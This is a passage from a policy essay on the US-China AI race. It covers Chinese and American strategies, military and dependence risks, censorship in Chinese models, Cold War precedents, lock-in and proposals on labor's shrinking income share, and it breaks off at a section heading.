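On the Brookings podcast from June, Kyle Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled." He means that its leaders expect AI to transform the economy and want it in factories, schools, hospitals, drug research and government offices, but mostly don't plan around AGI. Some founders of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI, however. In the United States, companies are racing one another to build it, and Chan thinks this drives their enormous spending on data centers.

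In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, Dean Ball, who worked on the White House's AI Action Plan, describes the American economy as a highly leveraged bet on deep learning, the technique behind today's models, and on compute as the main way to improve it. He thinks China's strategy has three parts: building AI into robots, drones and cars; following close behind American models and giving the results away; and putting existing models to work in businesses, especially factories. Each country has chosen a strategy that suits its strengths, which are software, cloud computing and finance in America and mass manufacturing in China. Ball doesn't love the Action Plan's title, "Winning the Race", because he says nobody knows where the race is going.

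Some people in Beijing hold much the same view. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University, compares the Americans to Daoists seeking immortality, and Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman (Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, a translation of his 2025 essay). But he worries about Chinese AI too. He expects AI to destroy jobs without creating many new ones, turn employment into a privilege, and divide people into those who control AI and those it controls.

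If Chan and Ball are right, China's government isn't mainly pursuing superintelligence, where Americans most fear a Chinese lead. That could change, and Ball thinks the world would become much more dangerous if China came to see AGI as Americans do. He thinks prominent Americans make this change of view more likely when they talk about using AGI to build a permanent American-led order.

### Military coercion

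A stronger Chinese military could affect people's lives most directly. The 2017 plan called for universities, companies and the arms industry to share AI research, and for the armed forces to use AI in command decisions, simulations and equipment. Chan's main worry is cyber operations. If China had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, it could have tried the model on American defences. He therefore wants the United States to keep its lead in a few narrow areas, including cyber.

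Taiwan has the most to lose. China claims the island, a democracy of about 23 million people, and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. If an advantage in drones or cyberattacks convinced Beijing that it could win quickly, the Taiwanese could lose their elections, courts and free press. For them, a Chinese lead might well be as bad as Bessent suggests.

It is harder to see how the same lead would change how Americans or Brazilians live. Bequelin recalls that after the 1991 Gulf War, Chinese military experts concluded that their country's forces were decades behind those of the United States. That gap was far larger than the months that now separate the two countries' AI models, yet China remained a one-party state and began modernising its forces. The comparison isn't exact, because Washington never tried to change China's government by force. But the United States, like China, has nuclear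 weapons, and it would presumably respond to a Chinese lead by trying to catch up.

R. David Edelman, who handled cyber diplomacy under Obama and appears with Chan on the podcast, is more concerned about accidents. He worries that a plane could go down in an incident involving an anti-aircraft system with some AI in it, and that shooting could start before anyone can explain what happened. An American lead wouldn't remove this danger, because it comes from both sides fielding unreliable systems.

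### Dependence on Chinese technology

Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyere make the boldest claim about dependence on China in the Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025). They think China is competing on scale and price, and that people everywhere will end up using Chinese platforms for everything from software to manufacturing. They expect those platforms to favour other Chinese products, until Beijing governs "the perceptions and behaviors of people, markets, and states".

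Some influential people in China would like a version of this. Di urges a "land-grabbing" campaign to get as many countries as possible to use Chinese AI, through subsidies, loans, diplomatic pressure and, if necessary, selling at a loss. He talks often with officials but doesn't speak for them. The State Council describes AI as an "international public good" and offers to help poorer countries build their own abilities. The two positions are compatible, since China can gain influence by helping other countries.

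According to Edelman, some American companies already run Chinese open-weight models despite being uncomfortable doing so, because the models cost about 5% as much as American ones. But a customer who has downloaded a model no longer needs the seller. Edelman compares using a closed model to eating in a restaurant, and using an open one to having the recipe. A government can order a company to cut off customers who use its closed model, but it can't take back an open model they have already downloaded.

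The fear of being cut off applies better to American models, most of which are closed. At the Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard from Europeans who worried that Washington might restrict services their companies rely on, though they worried about Chinese infrastructure too. Chen Yixin has made a similar complaint, according to the Ukrainian news report *Head of Chinese Intelligence Warns of Risks Linked to AI* (Sizov, 2026). He said that countries ahead in AI may use national security as an excuse to control technology, monopolise standards and build closed systems.

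Picarsic and de La Bruyere give a better example, social media. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, runs its own service and can change what users see from one day to the next. A Chinese company can do the same with any AI model that people use through its app. This dependence comes from who operates the service, so a government worried about it can require local hosting even without a better model of its own.

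### Do values travel with models?

A Chinese model could also affect people without any order from Beijing, simply by carrying the Party's limits wherever it runs. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing only the place names in political requests. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. Across ten models, these were the shares of English-language requests that the models refused outright:

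| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| American | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Other open-weight | 37% | 22% | 22% |

The refusals follow the Party's priorities quite closely. Chinese models refused 24% of requests to express support for the government but 54% of requests to organise people in support of it, even though the activity was peaceful and legal. China's censors worry more about organising than about opinion, because people who can organise for the government can also organise against it.

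In the table, Chinese models usually help with requests about politics outside China, which is fairly reassuring for someone in Canada or Kenya. They refuse about a quarter of these requests, while the American models refuse none, but Liu and colleagues found that comparisons between countries could change a lot depending on which models they included. Refusals are a much more serious problem for people who want to discuss China itself, such as exiles, journalists and the Taiwanese.

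A restriction's effect also depends on whether it is on the company's servers or in the model itself. A filter on the servers doesn't affect anyone who runs the model elsewhere, but a restriction learned in training comes with every copy, though a developer who has the weights can retrain the model. Both kinds seem to exist. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tested nineteen models on 50 factual claims critical of China, traced part of the censorship to providers rather than models. The "other open-weight" group in the table also refused more when a request was about China, but that group includes a model from Alibaba.

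Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, found political leanings in models from every region they tested. They had 19 models describe 3,991 public figures and judged how favourable the descriptions were. The results varied by region and language, but also among American models, and between Chinese models made for the home market and those made for users abroad. Chinese companies seem to adjust their models for foreign customers, presumably because those customers don't want socialist messages. All of these studies measure what models write, and none tested whether people who use a Chinese model for a year come to think differently about censorship or democracy, which is what people fear.

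Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute takes up the larger dispute in AI Frontiers' essay on the competition for AI's "soul". He distinguishes three models of how the competition could decide which values AI serves:

- *Breakaway dominance.* One country gets so far ahead that its values spread with its power, as British law, language and institutions spread with the steam engine.
- *Encoded values.* Each country builds its values into its products and works to get other countries to use them.
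- *Control regimes.* Rivals gradually negotiate rules for the most dangerous uses, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons.

Drexel thinks either side is unlikely to gain the breakaway dominance that American leaders mostly assume. He thinks nuclear diplomacy did more than nuclear superiority to defeat the Soviet Union. In 1953, for example, Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology, which improved America's reputation and pushed the Soviets into an expensive contest to build reactors abroad.

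Drexel's evidence includes the internet, which American engineers designed to be open and hard to control. China turned it into a tool of surveillance and censorship, with the help of American companies. Inventing the internet didn't let the United States choose the values it would serve. Drexel concludes that Americans need to work out what democratic AI is for, and proposes a presidential council or congressional commission to do it.

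But the example also weakens the case for fearing Chinese AI. If China could adapt an American technology to its own purposes, democracies should be able to do the same with Chinese models, particularly when they have the weights. China, though, had a powerful state that was determined to do it. A small country that buys a complete "smart city" system, with cameras and software already set up for the police, may lack the experts to change it, and its rulers may not want to. This suggests that a technology spreads its makers' values most easily to governments that already share them. American companies supplied some of China's equipment, so an American lead wouldn't necessarily keep surveillance tools away from such governments.

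### A lead only in factories and robots

A Chinese lead would most likely be partial. By the early 2030s, China could be well ahead in robots, self-driving vehicles and automated factories, while American models remain the best at science and software. China is working towards this lead. Its "AI + Manufacturing" policy calls for 1,000 model companies, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. Chan says China might succeed because it has the largest supply chain for robot parts and the largest manufacturing industry, so its companies can put robots to work, collect data from them and use the data to build better ones. Ball expects American robots to be smarter and perhaps safer, and Chinese robots to be stronger and more durable, but he thinks China may soon overtake America in robot software too.

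Most of the worry about values would disappear, because a welding robot doesn't need to discuss political topics like Tiananmen Square. A household robot that talks could run on either a Chinese open-weight model or an American one.

Dependence on Chinese machines would be worse than dependence on Chinese models, because nobody can download a motor or a battery. A country whose warehouses and hospitals ran on Chinese machines would need Chinese spare parts for years, and Beijing has already restricted exports of critical minerals. Edelman remembers the despair of American security officials over 5G, when the country had its new phone networks but relied on foreign hardware. Machines already in use would keep working for a while, giving buyers some time to find other suppliers, but factories take years to build.

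The military danger would remain too, and might be greater than if China led only in chatbots. Wars use up drones and missiles quickly, and a country that can replace them cheaply has an advantage that better software may not offset. America's lead would help it with cyber operations, intelligence and the design of new weapons. It is unclear who would win a war over Taiwan, but a Chinese government might think its chances were good.

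Daily life in most other places would change less than Bessent's words suggest. Goods would be cheaper, and factory workers in the United States, Germany and Japan could lose their jobs to Chinese competition. People there could still vote, sue and publish freely unless their own governments stopped them. In the earlier invented example, racing stopped being worthwhile once a rival's win was worth more than about half as much as a good American one. Many people outside Taiwan would probably value this partial Chinese lead above that threshold.

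Building better frontier models faster would also do little to prevent it, since America already leads in them. A sufficiently capable model might help American engineers design better robots, but someone would still have to build the factories. Ball advises putting robotics near the top of the priorities for government-backed investment and data centers, which already have plenty of money, near the bottom.

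## Whether the aims can wait until after victory

The fourth premise of the critics' argument is that Americans can't safely wait until after victory to take up the question of aims. Many people who want America to win in AI would postpone it, as governments at war often postpone arguments about housing and pensions. They can accept that a lead is only as good as its use, and even that Washington has neglected the subject, and still think it can wait.

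### The case for winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the case most forcefully in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so that a country two or three years behind would be as outmatched as Iraq was in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but Aschenbrenner puts the American-led coalition's technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

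If losing the AI race would be like Iraq's defeat, winning has to come first. A democracy that wins without a plan can still hold an election and make one, but it may never get to choose again if it loses. Sean Durns writes in the Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* that "there is no second place." This argument holds only if the loser is defeated as badly as Iraq was, and a lead of a few months between nuclear powers may not produce such a defeat. Even Iraq's defeat left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years.

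A second reason to wait is that aims divide people who need to stay together. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep adversaries from getting the same resources. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and taking the offer. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

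Members of such a coalition would disagree about taxes, health care, policing and much else, so some might leave if they had to agree on what AI is for before winning. The physicist Max Tegmark objects to the whole strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, mainly because he thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. If he is right, the winners may not get to choose anything after victory.

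The United States formed a coalition called Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to data centers. The coalition has said fairly little about what kind of society a winner should build. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI* lists the first partners as Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so a stricter test of democracy might have kept it out. But the coalition has had quarrels anyway. According to CEPA's *Pax Silica*, Washington wanted its partners to coordinate their export controls while it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25% fee. The analyst Pablo Chavez described this as Washington exempting itself from the discipline it expected of the coalition.

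Stating aims early can also help hold a coalition together. Roosevelt and Churchill published the Atlantic Charter, which promised self-government and better labor standards, four months before the United States entered the Second World War. In the same month as the Normandy landings, Congress passed the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education and guaranteed their home loans.

The third reason to wait is the liberal view that a free country has no single idea of the good life, and its government shouldn't devise one. Citizens pursue their own ends, markets respond to what they want, and elections settle the rest. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because "I don't know what the right values are", and he would rather trust experiment and the correction of errors. This is a good argument against a detailed blueprint, but it relies on elections, courts and a free press that still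 work after the race, and on property laws that a legislature has to write. So anyone who wants to leave the ends to citizens already has one aim, to keep citizens able to change their minds.

Finally, better AI might help people choose. Amodei suggests that it could gather citizens' opinions, find common ground and tell people which public services they are entitled to, though he admits that these ideas are vague and perhaps utopian. Gwern Branwen objects to asking AGI for a plan because good advice is useless if nobody will act on it, and that objection applies here too. Also, a citizen who asks an AI whether AI companies have too much power will get the answer from a product made by one of those companies. A more ordinary reason to expect better choices later is that in five years people will know much more about which jobs AI has replaced, so a policy on income will involve less guesswork.

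All four reasons assume that the society that wins the race will be much like the one that entered it. But a race can change a society in at least four ways before anyone wins.

### Rules that never come

Abiri sums up one common attitude as "win first, tidy up later". Officials who hold it believe that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any rule could, so they put off rules that might slow developers and expect to impose them once the lead is safe. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it depends on three assumptions: that the lead will last, that rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that being first adds more to security than the haste takes away.

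The evidence suggests that the lead lasts months in models and probably years in chips. Abiri collects evidence from other industries on whether rules slow companies down. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. A British program that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and companies that took part raised 15% more money. These examples show that a regulator can be quick, but not that rules are free, because drug companies' fees paid for more reviewers, and the financial companies admitted to the British program may have been stronger to begin with. Abiri also concedes that some rules are expensive, such as the Dodd-Frank banking law, which cost American banks over $50 billion a year.

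Abiri reports that a mandatory security assessment in China delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months, and reasonably cites this as evidence that China isn't a lawless competitor. The American lead in models is also about six months, so a similar delay in the United States could erase it. But most leading Chinese models later passed the assessment within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. If rules cause the longest delays when they are new, a country has a reason to introduce them before the race gets any closer.

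Fear of China doesn't always defeat regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The larger problem with putting off regulation until after victory is that nobody has to set a date for it. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the consulting firm American Global Strategies, accepts that regulation will be important for democratic values but says it "should not come at the expense of innovation". Almost any rule slows some innovation, so by this standard the right time may never come. Meanwhile, companies build products that customers rely on, which makes new rules more disruptive.

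Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will decisively win. America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and not interfere in Chinese affairs, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses. His example of a healthy lead is two years, and he thinks a lead of two months would leave no margin for safety. The present lead in models is much closer to two months than to two years, so a government that followed his advice could easily spend the whole race waiting to offer the deal.

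### Secrecy and new powers

A lead that a rival can steal isn't worth much, so Aschenbrenner wants AI companies to "rapidly and radically" tighten their security and to work with the intelligence agencies. This is reasonable if he is right about the stakes, but it also makes AI harder for outsiders to oversee. Companies that treat their models as military secrets screen their staff, publish less and may keep the best models to themselves. Outside researchers and journalists learn less about what the models can do, and members of Congress have to rely on what officials and companies tell them. People who might have objected to a use of AI don't hear about it until it is routine.

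*Against Aschenbrenner* calls Aschenbrenner's essay an example of "national securitisation", presenting an issue as a threat to the nation so that extraordinary measures seem justified. According to the paper, this framing makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out China stealing the models. In practice, though, officials can use secrecy meant for a rival against their own public.

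In American nuclear research, for example, government-funded doctors injected plutonium into 18 patients without their informed consent between 1945 and 1947. In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission instructed staff to keep secret any documents on human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. These documents would have done little to help the Soviet Union build a bomb. The full story came out only in the 1990s. A government can guard an AI model's weights and still publish what it uses the model for and how the model did in safety tests, but people have to insist on this while officials are deciding what to classify.

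AI can also increase the government's power without any new law. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record everything people say on street corners. Until recently there was little point, because nobody could have listened to it all. AI could transcribe the recordings, connect them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

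Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of a democratic coalition, still wants democracies to lead, and to use AI in their defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". But he thinks some aims can't wait until the coalition wins, and would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home right away.

There is some evidence that a country can accept such limits and stay ahead. The Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, from about 2020, calls AI a race that America "can and must win", but says the United States had rightly chosen not to compete with the Chinese Communist Party in using AI to control people, and had largely conceded facial recognition. America leads in frontier models anyway. However, America kept this limit only in part, since its police now use facial recognition too.

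### Power in fewer hands

The cost of frontier models already limits how many companies can build them, and a race with China adds political reasons to protect the biggest ones. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, which Abiri quotes, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. American Global Strategies wants a "light regulatory touch" in antitrust policy, so that the government doesn't punish companies for reaching the scale they need to train the best models.

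Military contracts then make the government and the company depend on each other. An army that plans its operations with one company's models can't easily replace them, and the company can't easily refuse the Pentagon if much of its income comes from there. Chatham House (2026) calls the growing presence of commercial AI companies in defence "patriotic tech" and warns that it could create a powerful "tech-military complex". Google, for example, dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons.

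Power could also concentrate in the executive branch. Dividing chips among competing companies seems more wasteful as the race gets closer. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Abiri cites, American officials consider using the Defense Production Act, a real 1950 law, to seize the data centers of companies that have fallen behind. Pooling them might well be the fastest way to build a better model, but it would leave whoever ran the project without an American competitor.

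Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button". Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A handful of people with an army of AI-controlled drones wouldn't need anyone else's cooperation. Amodei also worries about AI companies, and admits this is awkward because he runs one.

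This hasn't happened yet. Several American companies compete at the frontier, and the Pentagon can choose among them. Power is presumably easier to divide while there are still several companies than after the government has merged them.

### Early arrangements that last

Some arrangements last because people come to depend on them. In 1942 the American government froze wages to control wartime inflation but exempted insurance, so employers who were short of workers competed by offering health coverage. A ruling in 1943 and a law in 1954 confirmed that workers owed no tax on this coverage. President Truman's plan for national health insurance failed after the war, largely because doctors opposed it, and each year more families came to rely on their employers for coverage. The wage freeze, along with other causes, shaped how Americans pay for medicine. About half of them still get their insurance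 through a job, so a worker who loses a job to AI may lose health coverage too.

This is a mild form of lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that becomes very hard to reverse. It is mild because Congress could change the system at any time if enough members wanted to. AI might make some arrangements much harder to reverse, because it could remove the people who would otherwise resist them. Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator with millions of robotic police officers, near-perfect lie detectors and an army that never rebels. Such a dictatorship might last indefinitely, unlike any in the past.

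Aschenbrenner's essay is the best statement of the case for waiting, but it also contains one of the better arguments for limiting power before victory. He writes that anyone with superintelligence, not only China, would have the power to crush dissent and "lock in their grand plan for humanity", and would find it very hard to resist using it. He hopes that Americans will rely instead on "the wisdom of the Framers", who divided power because they didn't trust anyone with all of it. But if the temptation is as strong as he says, those limits should be in place before anyone has the power.

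No government has anything like this control today, and it may be impossible. But milder lock-in is common, and it is enough to show that delaying a choice can rule out some of the options.

### What the Cold War did to America

The United States has already been through a long technological contest with a communist rival, and that contest changed American society for better and worse.

The political scientist Harold Lasswell described the danger in *The Garrison State* (1941). He thought the world might be moving from societies dominated by businessmen to societies dominated by soldiers, the "specialists on violence". According to Roger Petersen's summary in *Lecture 2* (2003), Lasswell expected the new rulers to learn civilian management and govern autocratically. They would equalise incomes to keep people united, force unskilled workers and opponents to work, and hold back production that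 could have gone to consumers. He considered this probable but not inevitable. He also allowed for mixed forms in which political and business monopolists share power. These are closer than rule by generals to what people now fear from AI.

Fifty-nine years later, Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) asked why it hadn't happened. War and the threat of war usually lead governments to raise taxes, draft soldiers, control industry and suppress dissent. Friedberg concluded that the United States did less of this than it might have because Americans distrusted state power and had built that distrust into their institutions. Truman asked for universal military training in 1945, for example, but Congress never put it into effect.

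These limits may also have helped America win. The *Claremont Review of Books*, in its review of Friedberg, says the limits made it easier to keep the economy dynamic and the public willing to continue, while the Soviet Union wore itself out. It adds that if opponents of state power had got everything they wanted, America might have disarmed and encouraged Soviet aggression.

Friedberg's finding offers limited reassurance about AI, because distrust of government does little to stop power from concentrating in companies, which now have most AI capability. Americans who distrusted the state were usually content to let private companies make the weapons, and by 1961 President Eisenhower was warning of a "military-industrial complex".

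A country can also treat many of its citizens badly without becoming a garrison state. In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty investigations of federal employees. The accused often couldn't find out who had accused them. A common estimate is that the government dismissed about 2,700 people by 1956 and another 12,000 resigned. Eisenhower's 1953 version of the order added "sexual perversion" to the grounds for dismissal, and officials used it to remove gay employees. The government kept treating homosexuality as a reason to deny security clearances until 1995, four years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

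The same rivalry also led Congress to fund education. It passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The act provided about a billion dollars for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Students who took the money had to swear that they didn't support subversive organisations. Harvard and Yale withdrew from the loan program in protest, and Congress repealed the requirement in 1962.

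The historian Mary Dudziak describes a similar mixture in her book *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000). Soviet propaganda publicised American segregation, which embarrassed the United States in Asia and Africa. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education*, a case on segregated schools, that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". When the court ruled against segregation in 1954, the government's Voice of America broadcast the news abroad in 34 languages. But the State Department also took away the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who criticised American racism overseas. In Dudziak's account, the Cold War helped reforms that improved the country's image, such as equal rights in law, but did much less for Black Americans' incomes and housing.

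The Soviet threat was the same in all these cases, so it can't explain why some results were good and others bad. One difference is what officials saw as the weakness. Fear of disloyalty led them to investigate citizens, while concern about poor schools or segregation gave them a reason to fix those problems. It also mattered who could object. Congress debated the education act in public and later corrected it, while people under investigation often couldn't see the evidence against them.

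The good results also depended on people who had started much earlier. Supporters of federal aid to education had been losing in Congress for years before Sputnik, and the NAACP, the main civil rights organisation, had been suing over segregated education since the 1930s. Both groups had proposals ready when the Cold War gave other people a reason to listen. When Kimi K3 caused a similar alarm in July 2026, David Sacks already had a proposal for less regulation. People with other aims need to have their own proposals ready before the next alarm.

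The Cold War may still be too optimistic a precedent. It lasted more than forty years, which gave Americans time to undo some of the damage, and its loyalty investigations needed thousands of officials to read files and question neighbours. An AI system could do that work much faster, without relying on officials who could refuse to do it.

### Which aims can wait

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling any new technology: it is easy to change only while it is new, before people know what it will do. So whether a choice can wait depends on whether people will learn its effects while it is still easy to change.

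Some invented numbers make this more exact. A choice that people make now has a 50% chance of being right, and one that they make in five years has an 80% chance, because they will know more. If they don't choose, the race decides for them, and the result has a 20% chance of being right. Call the chance that the question is still open in five years s. Waiting then has this chance of a good result:

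0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

If people could never revise an early choice, it would keep its 50% chance, and waiting would be better whenever s was above one half. But if they can revise it as easily as they could change whatever the race produced, choosing early gives

0.8s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.3s

which is better than waiting unless s is 1. On these numbers, waiting makes sense only if the early choice would itself be hard to undo or would cost something, such as speed or an ally. This favours early rules that are easy to amend or that expire on a fixed date.

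Applied to the main aims, the test gives different answers:

| Aim | What happens if nobody chooses during the race | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| What to spend the gains on, such as research, schools or leisure | Little that a later Congress couldn't change | Yes |
| Tax rates, payments to people without work, working hours | Some people lose income, but Congress can change the rules in any year | Mostly, while voters keep their influence |
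| Who owns AI companies and data centers | Investors acquire property that the government would have to pay for if it took it | Only at a rising cost |
| What the police and intelligence agencies may do with AI | Agencies collect data and form habits, partly in secret | No |
| Who can command the best models and AI weapons | A few executives or officials do | No |
| Whether voters, courts and the press can reverse a decision | The people with the most capable AI may be able to ignore them | No |

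Premise 4 is therefore right about power and liberty, partly right about ownership, and mostly wrong about how much to tax and what to spend the money on. Only some of the aims must come first, and some are already being settled without much discussion. For instance, the Action Plan's instruction to automate Pentagon tasks is a decision about work as well as defence.

The aims that can wait also depend on achieving the urgent ones first. Hollywood's writers could win limits on AI in 2023 because the studios needed them to write. If AI does most of the work by the time Congress considers how to share the income from it, strikes will no longer give workers leverage. They will still have influence through their votes, provided that the people who control the AI have to respect election results.

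## Proposals for income, work and ownership

American workers' share of national income is shrinking while the US and China are still competing in AI. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies in the country earn from production. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers will probably receive less than half of this income for 2026 as a whole, which hasn't happened in any other year since 1929.

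That figure leaves out the self-employed. The official labor share covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. It was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), down from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main cause. In the second quarter of 2026 the share fell from 53.7% to 52.8% while corporate profits rose 9%, but one quarter is too short to show how much AI contributed.

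### Why a country can win and most people gain little

The income from a lead in AI goes first to the owners of the companies, chips and data centers. If American companies reached David Sacks's target of 80% of the world market, customers around the world would pay them, but an American who owned no shares would gain only through higher wages, lower prices or the government.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) works through an extreme case, which it doesn't offer as a forecast. In this case, AI makes productivity grow one percentage point a year faster than the Congressional Budget Office expects, and after 30 years the economy is about 35% larger than it would be otherwise. The unemployment rate is two points higher, and the share of adults in the labor force is four points lower. All the extra income goes to owners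 of capital in the richest fifth of households. People who keep their jobs get somewhat better public services but no more income, and people who lose their jobs are presumably worse off.

The government also collects less tax than one might expect from the growth. Dynan and colleagues estimate that it would tax this capital income at about 15%, compared with an average of 25.9% on all the income of the richest fifth. After 30 years, the federal debt is lower by 49% of GDP than in the official projection. The improvement is the same in a milder scenario with half the extra growth, in which well-paid workers share the gains with owners.

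A simpler example with invented numbers helps in comparing the proposals. Suppose national income, adjusted for inflation, doubles from 100 units to 200 while labor's share falls from 50% to 30%. Total pay rises from 50 to 60 and capital income from 50 to 140, so capital income accounts for 90 of the 100 extra units. The rise in total pay could mean that every worker earns 20% more, or that 20% of workers lose their jobs and the rest earn 50% more.

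Suppose the country has 100 households. The richest 10 own 80% of the capital and earn 30% of the pay. The next 40 own the other 20% of the capital and earn 45% of the pay. The remaining 50 own no capital and earn 25% of the pay. Without any new policy, the bottom half's income rises from 12.5 to 15, the middle group's from 32.5 to 55, and the top ten's from 55 to 130. The middle group gains mainly because it owns some capital, which provides 18 of its 22.5 extra units.

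If all 100 households had owned equal amounts of capital from the start, the bottom half's income would have risen from 37.5 to 85, even with the same fall in labor's share. A falling labor share does the most harm to people who own no capital.

### Growth and retraining

The Trump administration's approach is to encourage growth and help workers retrain, with little new redistribution. History gives this some support. Economies have replaced many jobs since the industrial revolution and most people ended up richer, though the people who lost the jobs often didn't. Dynan and colleagues cite a study of telephone operators, which found that ten years after mechanical switches arrived, former operators tended to be in worse-paid occupations or out of work. In places that lost factories to Chinese competition in the 2000s, employment eventually recovered, but almost entirely because new people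 entered the local labor market.

AI could displace people on a larger scale. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting that AI will do much for productivity, thinks AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

Retraining sometimes works. The most successful American programs screen applicants, train them for occupations that local employers are hiring for, and help with practical problems. Participants' earnings rose substantially and stayed higher. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost jobs to imports, also raised earnings over the following decade, though the effect had faded by the end of it. Congress let the program lapse in 2022. Relative to GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and job services as the average advanced economy.

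The same program offered wage insurance to workers over 50. If someone's pay fell from $45,000 to $37,000, it covered half the difference, or $4,000 a year, for up to two years. Dynan and colleagues report that the insurance got people back to work sooner without noticeably hurting their later earnings. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging, according to Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), which still recommends wage insurance.

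Anthropic's plan has three stages, which depend mainly on the unemployment rate, though Anthropic says governments should watch wages and labor's share too. At about 5% unemployment, the plan recommends training grants, wage insurance and investment accounts for everyone. At about 10%, it would add longer unemployment benefits and monthly payments to people who have used up those benefits. It would turn to a universal income or new taxes on AI only if unemployment passed its historical peaks, and Anthropic says it isn't yet ready to advocate any of these. But labor's share can fall a long way without mass unemployment, as it has this year. In the example, total pay could be 60 units with everyone still at work, and a government that watched only the unemployment rate would never get past the first stage.

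Even very good retraining does little to change how income is divided between pay and capital. Raising the bottom half's pay by a tenth would add 1.5 units, while capital has gained 90.

### Abundance

Heads of AI companies often say that everyone could also gain if AI made so many things cheap, or possible for the first time, that a person's income mattered less. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei suggests that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. In his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg promises everyone an AI that helps them pursue their own goals, and contrasts this with companies that want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole".

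A cure for Alzheimer's disease would be worth a great deal to a poor patient who could get it, but would barely show up in income statistics. A free tutor or legal adviser could matter a lot to people who could never afford one.

But AI can't make everything cheap. A household that spends a tenth of its budget on things AI could supply would save at most a tenth if they all became free, and its landlord might then raise the rent. The doubling of income in the example already allows for lower prices, so they can't be counted again. If anything, 15 units may overstate how well the bottom half does, since poorer households spend more of their money on housing, which AI may not make much cheaper.

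Winning also partly conflicts with abundance. Prices fall when rivals can offer nearly the same thing, and some American companies already run Chinese open-weight models because they cost about a twentieth as much. An American company with a long, secure lead could charge more, which would make its shareholders richer and leave its customers with less of the abundance.

Amodei himself doesn't rely on cheap services. Even in the earlier essay, he thought the current economic system might eventually stop making sense. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) warns that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", and proposes income support for a large part of the labor force if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base for this. It probably would, but Dynan and colleagues' estimates suggest that Congress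 would first have to tax capital more heavily.

### Cash for everyone

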